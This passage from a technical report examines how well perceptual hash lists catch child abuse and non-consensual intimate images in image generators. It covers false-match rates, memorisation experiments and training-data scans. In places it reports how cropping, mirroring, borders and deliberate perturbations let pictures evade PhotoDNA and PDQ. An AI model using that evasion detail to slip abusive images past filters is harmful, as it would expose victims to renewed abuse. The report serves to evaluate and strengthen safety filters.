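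Google's figures come closer to measuring bad matches, because they include the number of matches that reviewers rejected. According to the European Commission, reviewers did not confirm 10 of the 1,834 items that Google's hash matching flagged in 2024 (0.54%). In 2023, they did not confirm 18 of 1,576 (1.14%).

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider Meta's rate to be in line with their own estimates, but their estimates are shares of innocent pictures, whereas Meta's rate is a share of matches. Meta's rate therefore depends heavily on how much abuse material there is to find. With 1.5 million items of CSAM in its messages, Meta could have had 1,800 false matches, or several times that, and more than 99% of its matches would still have been correct.

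A check on a generator's outputs would find few true matches, because hardly any new picture is a copy of a listed one. If ten outputs a day matched correctly and 1,000 matched falsely, 99% of the matches would be wrong, even with the same hash function and threshold. An input check would probably do better, since some users upload existing abuse pictures. The 0.12% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the error rate to expect from a generator.

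Review also helps a generator less than it helps Meta, whose reviewers only have to recognise CSAM. When a newly generated picture matches a StopNCII hash, the reviewer sees only the new picture, because the listed one never left the victim's device. The reviewer can dismiss the match at once if the new picture shows a teapot, but if it shows a nude adult, which is the most important case, the reviewer cannot tell whether it copies the victim's picture or just has the same pose.

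### What a false match costs

The least harmful result of a false match is a refused output. The user loses a few seconds, runs the request again and usually gets a picture with a different hash. Even 32,000 refusals a day would affect only about one picture in 300, and users are already used to generators refusing requests for no obvious reason. A service could reasonably accept these refusals without review if it did nothing else with the match.

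A false match on an upload is more annoying, because the user's own photograph will match again every time. Someone who wants to brighten a wedding portrait cannot retake it. The refusal might also come with a message implying that the photograph is abusive, which would be upsetting, and possibly worse if the operator kept a record of it.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that appeals against account suspensions can take a long time, and that people may meanwhile lose access to their data and suffer damage to their reputation. Google restored 19 accounts in 2024 after 216 appeals by users in the EU, according to the European Commission, but hash-matching errors may not have caused all 19 suspensions.

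The most serious outcome of a false match is a report to the police. Because of the American reporting duty, a match with NCMEC's list could start an investigation, but the duty would not cover a match with a list of adults' pictures. No responsible operator could send 1,000 false reports a day, so it would need people to check the matches first. At a minute each, 1,000 matches a day would take about 17 hours, or two reviewers. At the looser threshold, 32,000 matches a day would take more than 60 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time looking at strangers' harmless pictures.

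An operator can use different thresholds for these decisions. It could refuse outputs at 175 and consider a report only for matches at 150 or below, after review.

### Lawful synthetic nudes

None of the experiments above tested lawful nudes of people who do not exist, which are the pictures most likely to be falsely matched. They are the same kind of picture as those on the lists and probably share many of their poses and framings.

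The closest test to this use is one that Apple ran on a collection of adult pornography, which found no false matches, according to the news report *Apple to tune CSAM system to keep one-in-a-trillion false positive deactivation threshold*. This is mildly encouraging, but Apple used NeuralHash to compare photographs of adults with a list of child abuse pictures. A generator that consulted StopNCII's list would use PDQ or PhotoDNA to compare adult nudes with other adult nudes.

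Dalins and colleagues had suitable material for testing PDQ, with 225,887 abuse pictures from police investigations and about 322,490 lawful pornographic ones. But they compared the bit biases in each collection, which does not show how many pictures would match. Steinebach tested similar poses using pictures of cheerleaders, but 2,000 pictures are far too few to measure how often false matches occur.

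Synthetic nudes could produce more false matches than photographed ones, because many users type similar requests and a model trained on conventional pictures may repeat the same few compositions. If one of those compositions is close to a listed hash, that one entry could block thousands of harmless pictures from different users. But small differences in pose may be enough to prevent most of these matches, as they were for the cheerleaders at 150 and 175.

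A developer could measure false matches by generating a million nudes of invented adults and counting the matches with each list. For the NCMEC list, analysts with access to the source pictures could then compare each pair and identify the false matches. Nobody could do this for StopNCII's list, so the developer would have to estimate the false matches from the total, assuming that a model asked for invented people very rarely reproduces a listed picture.

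## Missed matches measured on altered pictures

At a given threshold, how many altered copies of listed pictures a filter misses depends mainly on how the copies came to differ. Someone may have compressed or cropped a file without trying to avoid a match, altered it on purpose to avoid one, or taken two almost identical photographs a second apart. Published miss rates range from under 1% to 100%, largely because researchers tested different changes and disagree about which pictures count as the same.

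### Everyday changes

Steinebach made 11 altered versions of each of his 2,000 cheerleader photographs and 7 of each of 40,000 everyday scenes, then compared their PhotoDNA hashes with those of the originals. The table shows the share of altered copies that PhotoDNA missed at the two ends of the range he recommends.

| Change | Cheerleaders, distance 150 | Cheerleaders, 175 | Everyday scenes, 150 | Everyday scenes, 175 |
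|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong JPEG compression | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Shrinking | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Very slight crop | 1.4% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Slightly larger crop | 83.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% | 5.1% |

Compression and resizing hardly affect matching. At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA missed nine of the 2,000 cheerleader pictures at every level of compression and after every change of size, so it probably missed the same few hard-to-match pictures each time.

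Cropping is much more damaging. PhotoDNA shrinks a picture to 26 × 26 pixels and measures edges in 36 overlapping squares. Trimming one side shifts the edges towards neighbouring squares, which changes many of the hash's 144 numbers. Cropping affected the everyday scenes less because they were larger, so the same trim removed a smaller share of the picture. After the largest crop, which Steinebach tried only on the cheerleader pictures, PhotoDNA missed all 2,000 at both thresholds. A threshold of 250 would have caught 99% of the copies with the "slightly larger" crop, but some different cheerleader pictures already matched each other at 225.

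PDQ has the same strengths and weaknesses. Dalins and colleagues found its results nearly perfect on resized and converted pictures and far worse on rotated and cropped ones. They argue that rotation and cropping should count as adversarial, meaning that people do them to defeat detection. That seems to go too far for cropping, since people often crop photographs to fit a square frame or cut out a stranger. Counting crops as attacks lowers the reported miss rate for everyday changes without helping the filter catch cropped pictures.

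Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) ran the broadest recent test of PDQ, reported in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They work for a company that makes software for tracing where media comes from, though it did not develop any of the functions they tested. They applied 35 alterations to 2,000 product photographs from online shops and searched for the originals among 98,985 pictures. With each function's threshold set so that about one in 10 million unrelated pairs would match, PDQ missed 50.5% of the altered copies.

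That average depends mostly on which alterations were tested. PDQ found almost every picture after compression, resizing or changes of brightness and colour, and almost none after a substantial crop or a modest rotation. It also missed every copy that formed only part of a larger picture, such as a screenshot with an app's buttons around it. The miss rate would therefore be far below 50% on a platform whose users mostly re-save pictures, and far higher on one whose users mostly post screenshots. Estimating a real-world rate from these results would require data on how often people make each kind of change to intimate images, which nobody seems to have published.

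Across the hash functions that McKeown and Buchanan tested on a million Flickr photographs, mirroring disrupted matching more than any other change that left the content intact, with adding a border a distant second. For most of the functions, a shared border or visible watermark also made the hashes of unrelated pictures more similar. A border can therefore cause both missed and false matches. Software can fairly easily trim a plain border before computing the hash. The ISCC Image-Code, a perceptual hash with an international standard, includes this step, and it was the only perceptual hash in Kazempourradi and colleagues' test that handled an added border well.

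### Near-identical shots

People often take several intimate photographs within a few seconds, and each may be as harmful as the others. If the victim has only one of them and submits its hash, the others will match it only if the hash function is fairly tolerant.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified at least 4,629 portraits in CelebA that duplicated or closely resembled another portrait in the collection. PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of these at a distance threshold of 150 and 17.8% at 175. The looser threshold recovered about a quarter of the missed pictures, but false matches in the same collection rose from 1 to 32.

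NeuralHash missed 64.7%. It missed 77.3% when the researchers blurred only the faces, and 47.3% when they blurred the pictures heavily, which removes many of the differences between two shots. These rates overstate what Apple's system would have missed, because the researchers counted only identical hashes as matches, while Apple's documents indicate that the system would also have accepted close ones.

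Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say their PhotoDNA results contradict earlier claims of a miss rate below 1%. Steinebach's rate was below 1% only at a threshold of 175, and only for compression, resizing and the slightest crop. The new rates are still roughly 15 to 40 times his, probably in large part because the two studies define "the same picture" differently.

Steinebach made each copy from a single file with image-editing software, so the subject's pose never changed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel included identical pictures, the same picture with a different filter, and separate photographs in very similar poses. PhotoDNA is sensitive to where the edges in a picture fall, and turning the head slightly moves them.

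We have only one miss rate for the whole group, so we can only work out how large the effect of the definition could be. Suppose PhotoDNA missed 1.3% of true copies at 150, as in Steinebach's test, and half of the separate photographs. Separate photographs would then have to make up 47% of the group to produce an overall rate of 24.1%. If PhotoDNA missed all of them, 23% would be enough. Either share is plausible, so the definition could explain the whole gap.

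Cropping could also explain part of it. Two copies of one publicity photograph in a collection may be cropped slightly differently, and a small crop made PhotoDNA miss 13% of the everyday scenes and 84% of the cheerleaders. Reporting one rate for copies and another for separate shots among the 4,629 portraits would settle the question.

Kazempourradi and colleagues chose the opposite definition, counting it as an error if a second photograph of a product matched the first. PDQ made essentially no such errors in 1,000 tries. That definition makes sense for tracing where a file came from, but a victim of NCII would want a filter to block the whole series. A hash function's miss rate therefore depends on which of these two jobs is being measured.

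### The dispute over deliberate alteration

Researchers disagree about how easily someone can alter a picture so that it looks almost unchanged but no longer matches. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 photographs. Their simulated attacker could obtain the hash of any picture but could not see how the function computed it. The attacker had limited tries and could distort the picture only up to a set amount. An attempt succeeded if more than 30% of the hash's bits changed.

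They conclude that all three functions are notably robust under these conditions. Their results support this well for PDQ, where the best attack succeeded 1% of the time, and less well for NeuralHash, at 28%. PhotoDNA is hard to call robust, since the best attack against it succeeded 92% of the time. Earlier studies that gave attackers many more tries reported success rates of 90% against PhotoDNA and 73% against PDQ.

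The 30% criterion makes these figures hard to apply to a real filter. They probably understate how often PDQ would miss altered pictures, because its recommended threshold is about 12% of the bits. An alteration that changed 20% would escape the filter but count as a failed evasion in this test. The figures may overstate PhotoDNA's misses, because changing one of its numbers from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits but barely affects the distance that a filter would measure.

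Evasion also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues on 100 pictures, an attacker who knew how PDQ works evaded it with 22% to 97% of the pictures, depending on how much each could be altered. An attacker without that knowledge never evaded it. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the conditions they tested. But PDQ's code is public and PhotoDNA's has leaked, so an operator should not rely on attackers being unable to examine either.

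Madden and colleagues also propose flipping some of the hash's bits at random as a defence, so that an attacker gets unreliable feedback. With a tenth of the bits flipped, the best attack success rate fell to 27% for PhotoDNA and 2% for NeuralHash. If the service also used the altered hash for matching, the flipped bits would count towards the match threshold. A tenth of a PDQ hash is about 26 bits, which is most of the 31-bit threshold, even for an unchanged picture. The operator would then have to raise the threshold and accept more false matches.

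Altering pictures to evade matching may not be the main problem for NCII. Someone who reposts a former partner's picture has probably never heard of perceptual hashing, but may well crop the picture for other reasons.

### Hashes that tolerate more change

PDQ and PhotoDNA fail on crops because they record where things are in the frame. Newer methods use a neural network trained to ignore such changes. The network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, as in the first step of NeuralHash.

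One source of embeddings is DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model, meaning it learned from pictures without labels written by people. It was trained to give similar embeddings to different crops and recoloured versions of the same picture. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) introduces DINOHash, which uses a version of DINOv2 trained further to resist deliberate alteration and shortens its embedding to a string of bits. Copy-detection embeddings come from networks trained specifically to recognise altered copies, such as SSCD and the winner of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge.

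Kazempourradi and colleagues tested all of these on the same altered product photographs as PDQ, at the same rate of false matches.

| Method | Altered copies missed | Bits stored per picture |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 50.5% | 256 |
| PDQ, checking rotated and mirrored versions | 45.4% | 256 |
| DINOHash | 76.3% | 96 |
| DINOv2, smaller model, shortened with a secret key | 48.1% | 256 |
| DINOv2, smaller model | 38.8% | 12,288 |
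| DINOv2, larger model | 35.0% | 24,576 |
| SSCD | 28.8% | 16,384 |
| Image Similarity Challenge winner | 24.5% | 8,192 |

The competition winner missed less than half as many copies as PDQ. Most of the improvement came from crops and rotations. After a crop that left PDQ unable to match any pictures, SSCD ranked the right original first for 98% of them, and the smaller DINOv2 model did so for 91%. The best method found only 18% of pictures inside screenshots.

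DINOHash is newer than PDQ but did worse. It ranked the right original first for 77% of the altered copies, compared with 58% for PDQ, so in principle it recognises more of them. But with only 96 bits, unrelated pictures also had similar hashes, so the threshold had to be very strict. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* sets its threshold by assuming that the bits of unrelated pictures are independent, an assumption that failed badly for NeuralHash on portraits.

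The easiest improvement is to look up the PDQ hashes of all eight rotated and mirrored versions of an upload, which does not lengthen the list. This cut PDQ's miss rate by five percentage points without increasing false matches, almost entirely by matching pictures that had been mirrored or rotated by 90 degrees. Dalins and colleagues were less enthusiastic, because in their tests the extra hashes required a substantially different threshold and affected search times. According to Steinebach, Microsoft announced in 2023 that an update to PhotoDNA handles mirroring and rotation.

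The main uncertainty about embeddings is how many false matches they would produce. With a list of 2 million hashes, a rate of one false match in 10 million pairs means one for every five pictures checked. A generator would need a much lower rate. At one in 100 million, the lowest rate that Kazempourradi and colleagues could measure, SSCD missed 30.3% and the smaller DINOv2 model 42.9%. Even that rate would mean one false match for every 50 pictures. Many of the false matches were near-copies in the product catalogue, such as the same artwork on two phone cases, so the rates for pictures of people could be better or worse. The test needs to be repeated on portraits and lawful nudes before a service relies on these methods.

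When Kazempourradi and colleagues compared listed photographs with recoloured or rearranged versions of them, SSCD matched 139 of 216 and PDQ matched 31. Such matches count as errors in a catalogue, where a shop may need to keep two colours of a phone case apart. Some of them would help a victim of non-consensual intimate images, because there is no reason to let a recoloured copy of a listed nude through the filter.

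Running costs are a small obstacle. Kazempourradi and colleagues put the cost of processing a million pictures at $1.29 for PDQ, $0.66 for the smaller DINOv2 model and $2.81 for the competition winner. A list as long as NCMEC's would take up about 19 gigabytes with the smaller DINOv2 model and 0.4 with PDQ, and either would fit on an ordinary laptop. Licences may be a bigger problem, because the training data for SSCD and the competition winner was restricted to non-commercial use.

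Embeddings also reveal more about the original picture than PDQ hashes do. The shortened version of DINOv2 with a secret key is meant to prevent this, but it loses most of the improvement over PDQ. It would suit a list that analysts compile, since they can keep the key secret. With StopNCII, every victim's device would need the key, so it would not stay secret for long.

StopNCII would also have trouble switching to a new hash function, because victims would have to resubmit their pictures, and some will have deleted the files. Organisations that have kept the source pictures could compute new hashes from them.

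Those organisations could also compare each suspected copy with the stored original in detail, but in Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests this step found no additional copies at the same rate of false matches.

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, strengthen existing neural hashes against deliberate alteration without retraining them. Their system makes two changes:

- It compares many slightly noisy versions of the listed picture and the upload, and accepts the majority result.
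- It makes an imperceptible change to the original before anyone publishes it, so that later copies are harder to push out of range.

Across eight hash functions, the average success rate fell from 98.6% to 11.8% for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and from 20.6% to 1.3% for one without inside knowledge. However, some of the functions became worse at recognising ordinary edits, and each match requires many comparisons instead of one. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only very small changes to pixel values, not crops or rotations.

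The second change does not help with a photograph that an abuser already has. It would suit a generator better, because the operator controls the first published version of every output and could harden it before delivery. If somebody later added an abusive output to a list, altered copies of it would be easier to match.

### What changes with a generator

The three possible checks in a generator have to handle different kinds of alteration. Pictures in a training collection have usually passed through several websites, which may have compressed, resized or cropped them. Few people will have altered them to escape a developer's scan, so the relevant miss rates are those for everyday alterations, mainly crops and screenshots.

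A user whose picture is refused at the input check can alter it and try again. The operator can limit the number of tries or suspend the account after repeated refusals. Madden and colleagues' results suggest that such limits help considerably, at least against someone who cannot study the hash function elsewhere.

The output check runs on each picture before anyone can alter it. This is an advantage over a social network, which may receive the same picture after several rounds of cropping and screenshots. But the generator may already have changed a listed picture too much for it to match, and the check has no effect on a picture once it leaves the service.

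How much a generator changes a picture depends on the request. Kazempourradi and colleagues made 6,000 partly edited versions of 500 product photographs by pasting in other material, recolouring an area or filling it with new content. At a threshold that falsely matched about 1% of unlisted pictures, SSCD matched 99% of the copies when the edit covered 1% of the picture, but only 33% when it covered a quarter. A filter might therefore still match a listed nude after a user swapped the face, but probably not after the user replaced the whole background.

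Redrawing the entire picture with a generator reduces similarity to the original more than ordinary edits do. In a test on 200 generated pictures, *CHORD* (2026) measured similarity with DINOv2, on a scale where identical pictures score 1 and unrelated pairs scored 0.03 on average. Ordinary edits left average scores of at least 0.87, while redrawing reduced the average to 0.58. The test used no hash list or match threshold, but a threshold just loose enough to accept the ordinary edits would reject a typical redrawn picture, and one loose enough to accept both would probably match many more unrelated pictures. PDQ and PhotoDNA depend more on layout than DINOv2 does, so they would probably stop matching sooner if the redrawing moved things around.

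The input check is therefore more useful than the output check when a user uploads a listed picture, because it compares the picture with the list before the model changes it. An operator that runs only the output check would miss many cases where a hash list could have helped.

Invisible watermarks, which many services add to mark pictures as AI-generated, can also cause missed matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that adding one stopped 0.3% of pictures from matching their originals with PDQ, 5.7% with the smaller DINOv2 model and 17.7% with SSCD. A service that contributes hashes of its abusive outputs to a list should compute them after adding the watermark, because people will share the watermarked version.

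## Whether generators reproduce listed images: memorisation experiments

An output may closely resemble a listed picture because the model memorised that picture in training, because a user uploaded it for editing, or because the model has repeated a fake that is already listed.

Hash lists include some synthetic images. StopNCII accepts deepfakes and NCMEC has begun to add AI-generated abuse images, according to *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report by the US standards institute, NIST. A generator is probably unlikely to reproduce one of these fakes by chance. Services normally start each image from new random noise, so the same request rarely gives the same picture twice. A listed fake is more likely to return because someone uploads it, or because it has spread across the web and into the training data of a later model.

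### The first extraction experiments

Most of these experiments used diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. In the best-known one, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model. They picked the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in its training data and entered each one's caption 500 times, generating 175 million images. Because a model that invents a picture gives a different result each time, they looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 results were almost identical, and compared those results with the training pictures. They found near-copies of 94 training pictures by a strict measure of pixel distance, and of 109 when they also judged by eye.

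That is about one in 3,200 of the pictures they tried. The conditions strongly favoured copying, because they knew the captions and had chosen the most repeated pictures. Most of the copied pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the copies, so the model had memorised more than logos and posters.

Google's Imagen copied more than Stable Diffusion did. Carlini and colleagues recovered 23 of Imagen's 1,000 most repeated training pictures and 3 of its 500 most unusual ones, each of which occurred only once. When they searched Stable Diffusion the same way for 10,000 unusual pictures, they found none. They think Imagen memorised more because it was a larger model that had trained for longer on fewer pictures. Since three of the recovered pictures occurred only once, repetition is not strictly necessary, and a model could in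 principle reproduce a picture that somebody posted once.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 100,000 prompts written by real users, who do not ordinarily type captions from the training data. They used SSCD, the copy-detection embedding, to compare each result with about 400 million training pictures, roughly 40% of the total. About 1.2% of the results scored above 0.5, which usually means that the model has copied at least an object or part of a picture. Some were false alarms caused by plain textures, but the search would also have missed any copies of pictures in the other 60% of the data. A perceptual hash would probably miss many of these partial copies.

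Commercial services can reproduce training images too. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, also obtained copies from Midjourney, and *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten pictures that a later version, Midjourney v6, appears to have memorised.

### How close the copies are

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 1,826 prompts that other researchers had linked to 61 memorised pictures. Even with these prompts, only 39 outputs (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and they matched just 5 of the pictures. They then scored each picture with SSCD and compared its score with those of training pictures that the model had not memorised. By this looser measure, they could confirm that the model typically reproduced 36 of the 61. When they tested for occasional copies instead, they confirmed about 46.

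In most cases, therefore, the generator copied a picture's layout but changed the details. PDQ and PhotoDNA also compare layout, so they might match some of these outputs, but nobody seems to have tried. The prompts and the web addresses of the original pictures are public, so a researcher could hash the outputs and the originals and count the matches in an afternoon. Until someone does, we can't use a memorisation rate to work out how often an output check would find a match.

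### Repetition and the size of the training set

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, measured the effect of repetition by training a small model on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny photographs, after repeating 64 of them between 2 and 800 times. Counting repeats, these 64 photographs made up roughly a fifth of the enlarged training set, but a third of the model's outputs (16,605 of 50,000) were copies of them.

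In a second test with about 10,000 training pictures, those that occurred fewer than about 8 times never appeared in 100,000 outputs. If the model had redrawn its training pictures at random, one that occurred four times would have appeared about 35 times. But an internal measure suggested that the model had retained between 22% and 88% of the added pictures that never appeared, depending on how unusual they were. As *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out, a model may have memorised pictures that an extraction attempt fails to recover. This matters less for an output check, which does not need to block pictures that the model never produces.

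The size of the training set matters just as much. Majhi and Bagchi trained small models for the same number of steps on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images, then generated 500 images with each model.

| Training pictures | Copies among 500 outputs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 394 to 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 to 6 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

Training a model on 1,000 pictures for three times as long raised the number of copies to 24. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) explain that the training time a model needs before it starts to copy grows in proportion to the number of pictures. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) supports this with theory and experiments. With hundreds of millions of pictures, developers stop training long before that point. A picture that occurs hundreds of times is an exception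 because the model trains on it hundreds of times as often. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes models that memorise the repeated pictures and still generate new ones from the rest.

Abusers often train image models on small collections of pictures. NIST mentions websites for building image models that people commonly train on NCII. An existing model trained further on a handful of pictures may well reproduce them. *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) tried four methods of such training on microscope images, and all four tended to memorise a set of ten. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes memorisation in small add-ons to a model as relatively weak under standard training, so its experiments repeated some training pictures to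 strengthen it.

A model trained on a victim's leaked photographs is among the models most likely to have memorised a listed image. Its owner is unlikely to check its outputs for matches, because the owner wants those images. A company that hosts other people's models could check their outputs itself, and it might find more matches there than on its own general model.

### Removing duplicates from the training data

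Almost a third of the two billion pictures used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion were near-duplicates, according to research that Webster cites. Developers of later models removed many of them. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, compares models trained with and without near-duplicates and reports that removing them cut the number of potentially memorised pictures by a factor of five.

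Somepalli and colleagues found a similar difference between versions of Stable Diffusion. They identified about 50 pictures that each occurred at least 250 times in part of the training data. Version 1.4 copied some of them, while version 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates, copied almost none. However, the test with real users' prompts showed that version 2.1 still copied other pictures.

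Captions also affect copying. In their own training runs, Somepalli and colleagues found much less copying when each repeat of a picture had a different caption. They compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model. If people repost a leaked intimate image with the same name and wording each time, a model trained on those posts could be more likely to reproduce it, but nobody has tested this.

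Researchers disagree about whether newer versions memorise less. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) treats exact copying as much rarer in models whose developers removed duplicates from the training data, while *MMDT* (2025), a broad set of safety tests, ranks Stable Diffusion 2 as the worst of the models it covers. Much of this disagreement may come from counting different kinds of copying. Majhi and Bagchi tested Stable Diffusion 2 on 164 pictures that matched the captions of known memorised prompts, and could not confirm that the model copied any of them when given that picture's caption. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs copied some picture in the set, because the model had learned templates, such as a product photograph that recurs with a different pattern each time. A hash list contains particular pictures, so the rate of exact copying matters more for an output check.

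Removing duplicates from the training data should help with abusive pictures in particular, since the most reposted ones are the most likely to be memorised. It also works on pictures that no list contains. If the developer then scans the data and deletes everything that matches a hash list, an output check would find little except pictures that the scan missed and pictures listed later. The output check would probably miss the first group too. If the scan failed to recognise a heavily cropped copy, the model would learn the cropped version, and a reproduction of it would be about as far from the listed hash as the copy was. The output check therefore adds most for pictures listed after training.

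### Newer models

Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested Stable Diffusion 3 with 500 prompts that trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 2,500 images and saw no significant memorisation. But they acknowledge that the newer model may have memorised different pictures, which those prompts would not retrieve. They also say that nobody has assembled a set of memorised pictures for newer models. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) found verified examples so scarce for SDXL, another successor, that it had to create some by training the model further on 51 pictures.

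Researchers have mostly tested newer generators with prompts written for an old one, so the results don't show that newer generators hardly ever copy. Some recent models also work differently. Autoregressive image models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) selected the 5,000 pictures in each model's training data that were most likely to have been memorised, then gave the model part of each picture and let it complete the rest. The three largest models reproduced 698 (14%), 36 and 5 pictures. The 14% is a far higher rate than Carlini and colleagues found, but a user who types a request does not supply part of the original.

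None of these experiments is known to have used a real list of NCII or CSAM. They used public pictures, such as celebrity portraits and product photographs, partly because, as NIST notes, the laws against CSAM make safeguards hard to test. Researchers have found abusive images in public training datasets, but how often a model reproduces them is unknown. The rate could be lower than for celebrity pictures, which are widely copied online, or higher for a few images that people have reposted for years.

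### When the user supplies the picture

Researchers also learn very little about editing services from experiments with written prompts, because an editing model can return a near-copy of a listed picture without having memorised it. How often this happens depends on what people upload and ask for, so researchers can't measure it by studying the model. Operators could measure it by hashing the uploads and results in their logs and counting how many match the list.

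An editing service would probably see far more correct output matches than a service that accepts only text, but most would be redundant if it had already compared the upload with the list. Checking the output helps when it matches a listed image better than the upload does. This could happen when a user asks the model to extend a cropped photograph, since the autoregressive experiments suggest that a model could occasionally restore the missing part from memory. A service that offers this kind of editing has a reason to check both uploads and outputs.

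### New pictures made from ordinary ones

Carlini and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a recognisable likeness. They didn't count it as memorised because it was not close to any picture in the training data. The model had learned what Obama looks like from many photographs and generated a new image.

The same ability lets a model draw things together that never appear together in its training data. A model that has learned a person's face from news photographs and naked bodies from pornography of other people may be able to combine them. NIST calls this compositional generation in its report AI 100-4, and warns that it could produce sexual images of real adults who appear only fully clothed in the training data. A model could also combine ordinary pictures of children with sexual pictures of adults.

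An output check can't match a fake made this way, however good the hash function, because the list contains no original to match it against. The training-data scan also finds nothing to remove, because the photographs of the victim are ordinary and the pornography may be lawful.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, show how hard it is to prevent such combinations by filtering the training data. They removed every picture of a child that a detector could find, a much more drastic measure than using a hash list. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The best detector found 94% of the pictures of children. Models trained on the filtered data were still very likely to produce a child wearing glasses within 12 prompts, although the children looked at least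 six years older. They conclude that this kind of filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight models, which users can train further.

Deleting only known abuse images from the training data would leave far more images that the model could combine into new abuse images. It is still worth doing because it stops the model from reproducing the known ones.

### How many blocks would be right

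In the earlier example, a service makes 10 million pictures a day, with 10 correct matches and 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of its blocks (10 of 1,010) would be correct. These numbers are all assumptions, and the example also assumes that the check catches every reproduction. The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share correct |
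|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Only 1 reproduction a day | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 reproductions a day | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 reproductions a day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| The check misses half the copies | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Looser threshold, 32,000 false matches | 10 | 32,000 | 0.03% |
| Better hash, 10 false matches | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Twice as many pictures a day | 20 | 2,000 | 1.0% |

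The share of blocks that are correct depends on how the rate of caught reproductions compares with the rate of false matches, which is the length of the list times the probability of a false match per pair. The number of pictures doesn't affect this share, because correct and wrong blocks increase in proportion. In the starting example, one picture in a million is a caught reproduction and one in 10,000 is a false match. For half its blocks to be correct with a list of two million hashes, the service would need a false-match probability of about one in 2 trillion per pair.

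The figure of 10 reproductions is the most uncertain. If 1.2% of outputs loosely copied some training picture, as in the test with real users' prompts, 10 million daily outputs would include 120,000 such copies. One in 12,000 of those would have to be a close copy of a listed picture to give 10 a day. That seems high for a service that accepts only text prompts and whose developer has removed duplicates and scanned the training data, so the true share of correct blocks could be well below 1%. The share could be much higher on an editing service that doesn't check input pictures.

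An operator could make blocks more accurate by running each matched request again with new noise. Carlini and colleagues recognised memorised pictures because they recurred almost unchanged across runs, and identified 50 this way with no false alarms. Ten more runs for each of the 1,010 matches would add about 0.1% to the day's work. If this ruled out 99% of the false matches and kept all the true ones, half of the remaining blocks would be correct. Rerunning might work less well for conventional poses, which can also recur. It would not be suitable for matches with a CSAM list, since the operator would be deliberately trying to produce illegal material.

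## What scans of training data have found

A model can memorise a listed picture only if the picture was in its training data. Since 2023, four organisations have published counts of CSAM in the collections that developers use to train image generators or classifiers. Their counts are hard to compare because they matched pictures in different ways and only some of the matches went to anyone who could check them.

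### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022, and developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of it. LAION did not distribute the pictures, so each developer had to download them. The list also included a score for how likely each picture was to be "unsafe", which mostly meant pornographic.

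People had mentioned seeing abusive material in LAION-5B, but nobody had tried to measure how much there was before Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. David Thiel was then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied the abuse of online services. His team could not legally view CSAM, so he sent links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each picture and compared its hash with those of known abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the service accepted five queries a second by default. At that speed the whole dataset would have taken 37 years, so he had to guess where the abuse images were:

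1. He sent PhotoDNA the links that LAION's own scores marked as most likely to be unsafe.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may legally view such pictures. They confirmed or rejected matches, or recorded that they could not judge the person's age.
3. He took the embeddings of the confirmed pictures and looked for the entries in the dataset with the most similar ones. This gave him hundreds of thousands of new links to send to PhotoDNA.
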